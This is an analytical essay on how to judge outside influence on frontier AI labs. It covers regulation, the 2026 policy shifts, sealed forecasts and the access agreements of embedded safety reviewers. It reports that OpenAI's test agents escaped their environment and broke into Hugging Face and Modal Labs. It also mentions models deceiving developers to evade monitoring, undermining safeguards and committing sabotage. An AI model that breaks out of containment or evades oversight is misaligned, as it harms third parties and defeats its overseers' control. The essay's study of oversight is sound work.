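The third kind of useful evidence is agreement between opponents. Sutskever voted to remove Altman and Murati campaigned for his return, but they gave consistent accounts of the danger to OpenAI. Sutskever testified that executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. He also testified that he definitely did not think its destruction would have served the mission at that point. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted.

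Sutskever and Murati's agreement that the company was about to collapse is weaker evidence than it seems. Both helped build the case against Altman and then supported his return, so both benefit if people believe it. The number of employees who threatened to resign is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on either person's memory. But threatening to resign is easier than resigning, and nobody can know how many of the 700 would have left.

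Witnesses may also agree because one of them informed the other. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes Murati's testimony that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". Sutskever made much the same accusation in his memo. But he admitted that he had relied on Murati for the claim about the safety board and had not checked it with the lawyer concerned. He did not know whether the model had gone through the review, so on that point he and Murati count as one witness. Toner's testimony about Altman's resistance to oversight adds more, because as a director she could observe it herself.

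### Judging the advocate instead of the grant

Funders of political campaigns have faced similar problems for much longer. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, two writers on politics and philanthropy, argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011 that evaluating advocacy is a craft that relies on trained judgement, not a science. They compared the American campaigns for health care reform and for limits on carbon emissions. Both spent heavily for years, built broad coalitions and won over some businesses. In 2010 Congress passed the health care law, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mainly luck. If so, a funder who copied the winning campaign and dropped the losing one would have learned the wrong lesson.

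They recommended that funders spread their money over many bets and judge the whole portfolio over a long period. Better still, funders should evaluate the advocates themselves, by asking whether they adapt when circumstances change and whether others in the field listen to them. Peers' opinions need adjusting, because competitors for the same money tend to be too harsh and friends too generous. In Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, an interview with both men, Teles said that people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success".

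This advice suits a director better than counting victories does. A funder could ask executives and other directors whether they sought Karnofsky's opinion before making decisions, and whether they ever changed a proposal because they expected him to object. They might be able to answer in confidence without revealing what the board discussed.

The portfolio advice is harder to apply to AI labs because there are too few of them for a funder's good and bad luck to average out. The advice also works best when the most a funder can lose is the money it gave. Suppose a funder makes ten grants of $3 million each, and one succeeds and produces $50 million of benefit. The portfolio is $20 million ahead. If one of the other nine also does $40 million of harm, the portfolio is $20 million behind, and a funder who counted that grant as an ordinary failure would not notice. The critics of the OpenAI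 grant fear this kind of harm.

Relying on judgement also lets a funder excuse anything. In a later Stanford Social Innovation Review article, other evaluators rejected the view that advocacy evaluation is more an art than a science. Teles and Schmitt are right that no formula can replace judgement, but a funder can still write down a judgement and its reasons before the result is known, which is one of the best ways to reveal poor judgement.

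### What one investor's private requests achieved

Large shareholders often privately ask companies to change their behavior, much as a director or funder does at a lab. For *Active ownership*, Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2015) obtained one large investor's confidential records of such requests. The records cover 2,152 sequences of contact with 613 American public companies between 1999 and 2009. Of these sequences, 1,252 concerned environmental or social issues and 900 concerned corporate governance.

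The researchers counted a sequence as successful if the company made the change the investor had proposed, and 18% succeeded. *Active Ownership*, a summary of the research by Karakaş (2015), gives success rates of 13% for environmental and social requests and 24% for governance requests. Success typically took two or three rounds of contact and, on average, a year and a half. Investors who worked together succeeded more often, particularly on environmental and social issues, but collaboration makes it harder to tell whose request worked.

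In the year after a successful approach began, companies' share prices rose by 7.1% more than those of companies of similar size. Share prices did not react to unsuccessful approaches. In a difference-in-differences comparison of the two groups, profitability and governance also improved more after successful approaches.

These results do not establish that the requests caused the improvements, because the groups differed from the start. Companies were more likely to agree if they cared about their reputation and had the capacity to change, and such companies might have improved without being asked. A company whose managers were already turning it around would also find it easier to agree. The investor tended to approach large, mature companies that were performing badly, some of which would have recovered anyway.

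The 18% success rate doesn't measure influence either, since some companies would have made the change without being asked. Suppose 10% would have done so. If the companies that received requests were otherwise no more likely to change than the rest, then at least (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.18, or 44%, of the changes would not have happened without the request. This lower bound is for what is called the probability of necessity. To replace the assumed 10% with an estimate, the researchers would have needed to know how often similar companies made the same changes without a request.

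The study's main strength is that the investor recorded its failed attempts. Stories about influence on AI labs usually leave these out, and a success is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts were made. Suppose a director makes ten unrelated requests during a term on a lab's board, and there is a 13% chance that the lab would have done each one anyway. Even with no influence, the director has a 75% chance of seeing at least one request come true. A funder who hears about one success should therefore ask how many other requests the director made and what happened to them.

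## What can regulators show about the effect of laws and investigations?

Regulators can fine labs and make them hand over documents, but they mostly measure compliance, and a lab can comply with a rule that didn't change its behavior. If every lab had published a safety framework before a law required one, all of them would comply and the law might have had no effect. A law can also have an effect without full compliance. Suppose a law requires labs to report serious incidents, and one lab reports only half of them. If it would have reported none without the law, then the law caused every report it made.

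Changes in developers' behavior are difficult to attribute to California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, because legislators conceded that much of what it requires was already happening. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) states in its opening findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of safety frameworks as a best practice. The legislators complained that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail.

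The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. They must publish and follow a framework, and explain any material change to it within 30 days. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including cybersecurity, outside assessment and the risks from models it uses internally. A developer that rarely invites outside assessors can comply by saying so. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

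The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the binding AI Act. More than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. As Zhu describes, signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act. Comparing signatories with other companies could therefore show, at most, what the Code adds to the Act, and even that would be doubtful because the signatories chose to sign.

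### Codification, anticipation and locking in

Codification means that lawmakers copy into law what labs already do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares six American state bills with European rules and voluntary frameworks, and finds that the most demanding bills failed while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and none of the newer state bills included that requirement. California's legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it before the final vote. New York's legislators dropped a similar duty after fierce opposition.

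If bills tend to pass when they require little change, existing laws will tend to have small effects. A regulator should therefore look for effects where a law goes beyond common practice. Illinois, for example, has approved a bill that requires outside evaluation. The regulator should also check whether a lab influenced the law. Anthropic published a model transparency framework in 2025 as a recommendation to legislators, so a match between a law and Anthropic's practice may mean that Anthropic influenced the law.

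Anticipation means labs change before a law applies because they expect it. Locking in means a law stops labs from later giving up something they already do. Both effects are real, but a simple comparison of labs before and after the law's start date will miss them. The table uses invented numbers to show how many of ten labs follow a safety practice.

| What the law does | Before the bill | Just before the law applies | Two years later | Two years later without the law |
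|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codifies only | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Changes labs in anticipation | 4 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Locks in a practice | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Changes labs once it applies | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 |

In the first three rows, nothing changes after the law applies, even though the law makes a difference at five labs in the second row and four in the third. Starting the comparison before the bill would reveal changes that labs made in anticipation of the law, but it would also attribute the effects of anything else that happened in the meantime to the bill. No start date would reveal the locking in of existing practices.

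Other evidence can distinguish the three explanations. Codification is the likely explanation if labs had the practice before anyone proposed the bill and if developers the law doesn't cover also follow it. To test for anticipation, a regulator would look for internal drafts or legal advice that cite the bill, and for changes on subjects that labs had ignored until they appeared in the bill.

The best evidence that a law locked in a practice would be a lab's plan to drop it, if the lab's lawyers blocked the plan because of the law. Without such evidence, a regulator can compare what labs under competitive pressure do with practices the law requires and practices it leaves optional. If labs keep the required practices and drop the optional ones, the law may be the reason, unless the required practices were also cheaper to keep.

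Anthropic's February 2026 revision fits that pattern. Within two months of SB 53 taking effect, the company dropped its implied promise to pause, which the law did not require, and kept publishing a framework, as the law required. But publishing a framework takes little effort and Anthropic had done it since 2023, so this is only weak evidence that the law locked the practice in. The revision is much better evidence of what SB 53 still allows. A lab must have a framework and follow it, but can weaken it at any time if it publishes its reasons. SB 53 might encourage weaker promises, since a lab that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write easier ones.

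### Evidence since the laws took effect

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues wrote that it was too early to assess the new laws. SB 53 had been in force for only about a month. The evidence since then is limited, and most of it concerns documents.

Zhu compared framework revisions before and after 1 January 2026. Companies failed to make clear 60% of their material changes in the three earlier revisions that came with an explanation, and 67% in the five later ones, so there is no sign that the duty to justify changes made revisions easier to follow. This is not very surprising, because a company can explain why it revised a framework without listing everything it revised. Among changes to existing commitments, 78% weakened, removed or moved a commitment before that date, and 72% did so after it. Zhu warns that so few revisions cannot support a causal claim.

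Another of Zhu's figures gives more support to the idea that the laws had an effect. New commitments made up about 26% of material changes in the six revisions before 2026 and 43% in the six after. Labs may have been adding subjects that the laws told them to cover. However, Meta added 57 of the later commitments, nearly half the total, and without Meta the later share would be 32%. Meta had not signed the Code as of December 2025, so a promise to follow it cannot explain Meta's additions, though SB 53 or the AI Act might. Zhu has published the data, so someone could check whether the additions mainly cover SB 53's ten subjects. If they cover other subjects just as often, the law probably did not prompt them.

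Using 1 January as the dividing line also hides any changes labs made early because they expected new rules. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision counts as "before", although the EU had already published its Code and California's governor signed SB 53 that month.

The clearest evidence of a law's effect is in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company introduced in December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect. In it, Anthropic promises to publish a justification within 30 days of any material update. Zhu found the wording of this promise almost identical to the statute's, so the law almost certainly prompted it. The wording doesn't show whether anyone at Anthropic then tested or guarded a model differently.

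Incident reporting should be a better place to look for an effect, since labs had no comparable duty before. SB 53 requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or injury. The definition also covers catastrophic harm, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts if it also shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

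In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico's finding that California's disclosure rules did not cover the break-in. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. California therefore cannot credit its reporting rule for the disclosure, and a year without reports would not show that labs had no serious incidents.

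In Europe, it is unclear which AI incidents labs must report. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute suggests that uncertainty about what must be reported may be part of the reason. If a regulator and a lab disagree about what the law covers, a low number of reports could mean that the lab is safe, is breaking the law, or reads the law narrowly.

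Better information may come from the annual summary of reviewed incidents that the Office of Emergency Services must produce from 1 January 2027. The summary will be anonymous and the underlying reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders will see little beyond totals. State officials will be able to learn more, because a lab that redacts a document it publishes under SB 53 must keep the unredacted information for five years, which gives investigators time to request it.

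### Regulatory risk as an argument inside companies

A law can also change a company by strengthening the position of employees who already wanted to be more careful. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people from 13 companies in 2023 about what had led their employers to take responsible AI more seriously. Nearly all mentioned legal compliance, especially fines.

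Some companies went further than the law required. One participant in finance said their employer did so because it expected the law to tighten. Another thought that companies that did nothing voluntarily would end up with harsher rules. But one participant pointed out that a company might hold back from voluntary measures in case they conflicted with a later law, and five said that real or imagined legal constraints had hindered their work.

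One participant said that companies fear even a weak lawsuit because the other side could obtain embarrassing documents. If so, an investigation may influence a company even if it doesn't end in a penalty, and a regulator who counts only fines and settlements will underestimate its effect.

The pattern extends well beyond these 16 people. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, found that staff frequently cite regulatory risk to win support from managers. The prospect of regulation often led companies to write internal policies, create specialist jobs and set aside money before any enforcement began.

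A law lowers risk only if staff use it as an argument, managers provide resources, the resources change how the company builds or releases its models, and the change makes the models safer. The interviews support the first step well, the second moderately, and the last two very little. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork that satisfy the regulator but doesn't change its products. Legal scholars have described American companies responding to anti-discrimination law in the same way. The argument from regulatory risk also often fails, since more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies gave this work a lower priority than other AI development.

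These findings may not fully apply to the leading labs. Most of the studies concern older kinds of AI and problems such as bias and privacy, and Deng and colleagues ask for research on labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic because those labs may work differently. One person interviewed by Wang, Datta and Dickerson spoke of liability in the billions, whereas the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million. People who won a budget by citing a law may also overestimate how much the law helped. An investigator with access to a lab could compare budget requests that cited SB 53 with requests that did not, but the comparison could mislead because staff would tend to cite the law where managers had little choice but to agree.

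### August and September 2026

The labs appeared to change their minds about regulation in late summer 2026. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. By 11 September it was also calling for binding national rules, according to Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026). The next day, leaders of four of the biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. According to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay at 10 a.m., and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it later that day.

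Several pressures had been building. The table combines these events with others from Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* and *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, and from Dent's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development | Statement |
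| Early June | OpenAI agrees to voluntary federal review of its models before release | Commitment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs | Incident |
| Late July | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies have signed a petition for an international means of slowing development | Staff pressure |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 | Statement |
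| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra after a delay over cybersecurity concerns | Action |
| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that no lab can responsibly go on at full speed for much longer | Statement |
| 8 September | The researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and accuses it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly | Staff pressure |
| By 11 September | OpenAI calls for binding national rules while legislators press for action before the November elections | Statement and political pressure |
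| 12 September | Leaders of four labs endorse a slower pace | Statement |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI over the break-in | Legal action |

Coxon resigned 18 days after OpenAI's request to California, so the resignation cannot have prompted that request, though it may have influenced what the labs' leaders said on 12 September. The break-in came after Anthropic's and OpenAI's June statements, so it cannot explain them. OpenAI's support for regulation in September 2026 reversed its opposition to SB 53, but was partly a return to its position in 2023, when, according to CSIS, it openly favoured licensing the most powerful models.

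The details of the August request are good evidence that the break-in shaped it. OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to apply to conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. That closely matches what its agents had done to Hugging Face. A company responding only to the coming elections would have had less reason to choose those details.

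The incident does less to explain why OpenAI went to the legislature instead of just tightening its own rules. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the labs' only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause, and monitoring and incident reports would be mild by comparison. OpenAI's narrow wording also fits this explanation. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their statements were an attempt at regulatory capture or an election-season trick.

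Some of the pressures were not independent. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' petition, so the petition is weak evidence that staff forced the company to change its position. Musk, Altman and Hassabis were all responding to Amodei's essay. Their agreement shows that one lab's leader can influence when the others speak, but it doesn't show that all four changed their views independently.

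The labs' actions changed less than their statements. After the break-in, OpenAI paused part of its model development, which was a real sacrifice, and delayed GPT-6 Astra. But the pause came before its appeals for regulation, and it released Astra three days before Pachocki's warning. Altman also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That would be a sacrifice only if the company had otherwise been ready to sell them. The New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. None of the four leaders gave up a particular model or training run when they endorsed a slower pace on 12 September.

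California's lawsuit came two months after these statements, so it cannot have caused them. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports the state's allegation that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. An investigation could have influenced OpenAI if the company knew about it in August, so it would help to know when the state first wrote or called about the break-in. OpenAI later announced its embedded outside assessors on the day California sued. It must have negotiated with them before then, so the filing itself did not bring them in, but a warning that a lawsuit was coming might have contributed to the decision.

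On this evidence, the break-in probably contributed most to OpenAI's August request. The September statements are harder to attribute, because the break-in, the staff's warnings and the threat of harsher laws were all reasons to make them, and any two might have been enough. SB 53 as it stood did not apply to the break-in and probably contributed little. Regulators can argue more strongly that the prospect of new laws affected what the labs asked for. To support that argument, they would need drafts of OpenAI's proposals, especially any written before the break-in.

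### A request that Washington made and withdrew

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, sometimes before their release. On 11 October 2026 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute early access to new models, and had since reversed that decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carries Reuters' account of the report.

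This could be much better evidence of influence than the events of August and September. If a lab stops sharing models when a government asks it to, something else may have caused the change. But if the lab also resumes sharing when the government withdraws the request, that other cause would have to start and end when the request did. California's safety agency chose workplaces at random. When nobody can do that with labs, a request that is made and then withdrawn is one of the closest substitutes.

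Invented figures can illustrate the advantage. Suppose a lab that responds to the request has an 80% chance of stopping promptly, and a lab that ignores it has a 10% chance of stopping at that time for its own reasons. Stopping then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.10, or 8. Suppose their chances of restarting promptly after the reversal are 80% and 20%, respectively, a ratio of 4. If the two changes are independent under each explanation, their combined likelihood ratio is 8 × 4, or 32.

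A regulator can use this argument only if it knows that the labs stopped sharing models and later resumed. The Straits Times reports that the administration changed what it wanted, but not whether either company withheld a model or resumed sharing. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The episode is therefore evidence that the administration tried to influence the labs, but does not yet show that it succeeded.

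The British institute could settle much of this by publishing the date it received each model. A useful comparison would be the American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. If labs kept sharing models with the American body while withholding them from the British one, general haste or secrecy would not explain the difference. The number of releases also matters, because a lab that released nothing while the request was in force would have had no chance to comply or refuse.

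Even if the sequence of dates matched, other explanations would be possible. CSIS reports that on 12 June the federal government used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. If Anthropic withheld those models from British testers, it might have done so because of that binding order, and the informal request might have had no effect. The reversal became public less than two weeks after the labs signed the White House Accord, which committed them to more outside scrutiny, so they might have wanted to resume British testing anyway. An investigator could separate these explanations by checking whether labs also withheld models that the export order did not cover, and whether they resumed testing before or after Washington withdrew its request.

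## How can influence be recorded so that it can be checked later?

Many doubts about outside influence come from missing dates. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in its draft safety framework before Anthropic published one, or when OpenAI first planned to ask California for a stronger law. An outside party can prevent this problem in its own work if, before trying to change a lab's mind, it writes down what it expects the lab to do.

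Memory is a poor substitute for a written record, because knowing what happened changes what people think they expected. In a 1975 study by Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, people estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their estimates, they tended to remember higher figures than they had given for events they believed had happened. Managers who have added a safety test may likewise believe they always meant to, while the reviewer who asked for it has reason to remember more resistance than there was.

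The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company staff who raise concerns, sent OpenAI an assessment of the company's three-page whistleblowing policy, and OpenAI later published a 13-page replacement. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new policy significantly or partly addresses 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the assessment arrived. California's SB 53 is another possible cause, since the new policy refers to it. AIWI may have contributed to all eight changes or to none. A copy of OpenAI's draft from the day before it received the assessment would largely settle the question.

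### Sealing a forecast before giving advice

The reviewer first asks the lab for its current plan in writing. Working documents are better than a summary written for the review, because a lab might leave a test it already intends to run out of the summary and later present it as a concession.

The reviewer writes down the advice, a forecast of what the lab will do without it, and the reasons for the forecast. The forecast should be specific enough for a stranger to judge whether it came true. "The lab will take safety more seriously" is too vague, but "the lab will finish this test before releasing this model" is precise enough.

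Next, the reviewer seals the file by giving a copy to an independent custodian and publishing its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The reviewer should number every record, since someone who sealed ten contradictory forecasts could otherwise reveal only the one that came true. Adding random characters to the file before hashing it stops outsiders from guessing a short forecast and checking the guess against the hash.

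The reviewer gives the advice only after the plan and the forecast have been recorded. After the lab decides, someone who took no part in the discussions compares the decision with both.

Suppose a lab's plan of 1 May lists four safety tests before a release on 12 June. A reviewer wants a fifth, to check whether the model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. An engineer has already built a prototype of this test, so on 4 May the reviewer estimates a 30% chance that the lab will run it before the release even if nobody asks. The reviewer estimates a 75% chance if they do ask. The reviewer seals both figures and makes the request the next day. The lab runs the test and releases the model on 19 June, a week late.

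If both estimates are sound, the probability that the lab needed the advice in order to run the test is at least (0.75 − 0.30) / 0.75, or 60%. Without a record, a proud reviewer might later put the 30% estimate at 5%, which would raise that minimum to 93%. The reviewer made no forecast about the release date, so the record doesn't help show whether the test caused the delay.

Reviewers can also use the record to check the lab's claims. If managers say they had always planned the fifth test, they have to explain why it was missing from the plan of 1 May. They may have a good explanation. For example, an engineer may have proposed the test on 28 April, but the proposal had not yet reached the people who wrote the plan. In that case the 30% was probably too low, and the reviewer should say so.

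### Scoring forecasts over many decisions

One decision cannot show whether 30% was a good estimate, because once the reviewer has given advice, nobody can observe what the lab would have done without it. The reviewer can learn more by also forecasting decisions on which they then give no advice.

A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

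where the outcome is 1 if the lab acts and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The decisions in the table are invented.

| Decision on which the reviewer gave no advice | Forecast that the lab would act | Did it act? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a failed test | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Publish the test results | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
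| Hire outside testers | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Extend the monitoring of internal use | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| Delay the release | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The average is 0.17, and most of the error comes from underestimating the lab's willingness to extend its monitoring.

A reviewer who wants to look influential has a motive to forecast a low chance that the lab will act, because anything the lab then does will seem to be the reviewer's achievement. The Brier score, where lower is better, discourages this. A reviewer who believes the chance is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.25 by saying 10%. But the penalty applies only to decisions on which the reviewer gives no advice, so the reviewer must not know in advance which those will be. The reviewer can make all the forecasts first and then draw lots to decide where to give advice. The lottery should cover only optional suggestions,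 because nobody should withhold a warning about a serious danger for the sake of an experiment.

Suppose a reviewer lists 40 optional improvements, forecasts that the lab would make 30% of them unprompted, and draws 20 to recommend. The lab then makes 13 of the 20 recommended improvements and 9 of the other 20. The difference suggests that the advice produced four extra improvements. This is a better estimate than the seven found by comparing 13 with the forecast of six, because the lab also made three more improvements than forecast where it received no advice. The estimate is still rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about two fewer improvements to ten more.

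The lottery measures only the effect of asking. If the lab is more careful about all 40 items because a reviewer is in the building, both groups benefit and the comparison doesn't show that effect. The lab also must not see the forecasts, because its managers might act to prove them wrong.

### METR's reviews of two versions

METR has published something close to this kind of record for a document. It reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, meaning the risk that the model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) dates each exchange. Anthropic shared a draft on 11 February 2026, METR sent back a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic supplied a revised report on 3 March. METR published reviews of both versions and a list of the differences between them. METR (2026) recommends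 the first review because it covers the report as METR originally received it.

In the second review, METR dropped two issues it had classed as significant, six minor ones, and one that Anthropic had earlier settled in private correspondence. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had not explained clearly enough which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage.

There is good evidence that METR influenced the document. The revised report came only six days after METR's draft review, and METR says Anthropic made the revisions in response to its comments. However, a team inside Anthropic had also been reviewing the report. If that team raised the same points, Anthropic might have made some of the same changes without METR.

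The differences do not show that Anthropic changed its conduct. A company can answer an objection to its reasoning by rewriting a paragraph, without changing how it tests or monitors its models. METR's second review still recommended changes in practice, such as expanding the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. To credit METR with such an expansion, an evaluator would need to know the coverage before and after the review, and what monitoring Anthropic had already planned.

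METR used the same procedure for another Anthropic report that spring, except that it wrote one review of the text as it stood on 27 April and another of the text as it expected Anthropic to revise it (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). The second review dropped one significant issue and one minor one. Anthropic had written that none of the 16 employees it surveyed thought Opus 4.6 met a certain capability threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add the word "modest" to its description of some technical improvements.

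METR published these expectations, so anyone can check them against the final report. But correcting how the survey is described would not improve the survey itself. METR also recommended a larger sample and more neutral questions, so Anthropic's next survey would be a better place to look for an effect on its practice.

The first versions are valuable because a reviewer's influence is hard to see in a finished text. METR (2025) says that in a 2025 pilot, Anthropic's report and METR's review both went through several revisions as the two organisations exchanged evidence. During the 2026 reviews, Anthropic could still have vetoed publication, but it let METR say publicly that the work was under way. If a review had never appeared, outsiders would have had reason to ask why.

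Reviewers can keep similar records of advice about tests, which a lab cannot follow just by editing text. According to METR's *Updates*, in October 2025 METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments with gpt-oss, an open-weight model, along with details of OpenAI's follow-up. A sealed forecast for each recommendation would have made it easier to judge which ones OpenAI needed.

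### The access agreements of October and November 2026

A reviewer can record only what the lab reveals and publish only what the contract allows. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. Сизов reports that the six-person team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. Anthropic can require METR to redact some material, including customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how Anthropic builds its models.

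The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and also approves the staff Transluce sends. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the matter to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

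| Lab and reviewer | What the reviewer examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Models, safety practices, incidents and risk management | METR publishes. Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in categories fixed in advance |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
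| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and probably its monitoring systems | OpenAI's general terms allow independent publication, with redactions of confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Transluce controls its report. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
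| OpenAI and Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before the findings come out. A delay can keep attackers from learning of a weakness before OpenAI has repaired it, but it also lets OpenAI announce the repair first and present it as its own initiative. A sealed, dated copy of the finding would let others check later whether the finding came before the repair.

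A reviewer may still be unable to see how a lab reached a decision. OpenAI's assessors have agreed to study models, training, tests and monitoring, but not how managers weigh the results when they decide on a release. Apollo Research can publish what employees say only with OpenAI's attestation or independent proof. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it can disclose a refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. METR has a better chance of seeing how Anthropic makes decisions because METR's staff can talk to employees more freely and its remit includes the company's practices. But access to employees and internal tools does not by itself let a reviewer observe managers making decisions.

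OpenAI's terms have disappointed many people who wanted more oversight. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access Altman promised. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Transluce has committed to publishing what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This record would help someone evaluating outside influence. Future agreements could also cover advice, by guaranteeing that a reviewer may publish when it made each recommendation and whether the lab followed it, even if the details stay secret.

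### Do reviewers who depend on a lab tell the truth?

Critics suspect that reviewers who need a lab's permission to work there will soften their findings, or exaggerate their influence to justify staying. The best experimental evidence on softened findings comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured emissions and reported them to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

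*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked on with the regulator. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a reformed system in which auditors were assigned to plants at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund, and independent engineers repeated a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

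Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney gases. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest firms. Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

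The parallel with AI reviewers is closest in how reviewers are chosen and weakest in how they are paid. Labs choose their reviewers, as the plants did, and can decline to renew an agreement. But Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR accepted no payment from Anthropic for its 2026 study of the company's research speed, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR had raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources by August, so it doesn't need a lab's fees to survive.

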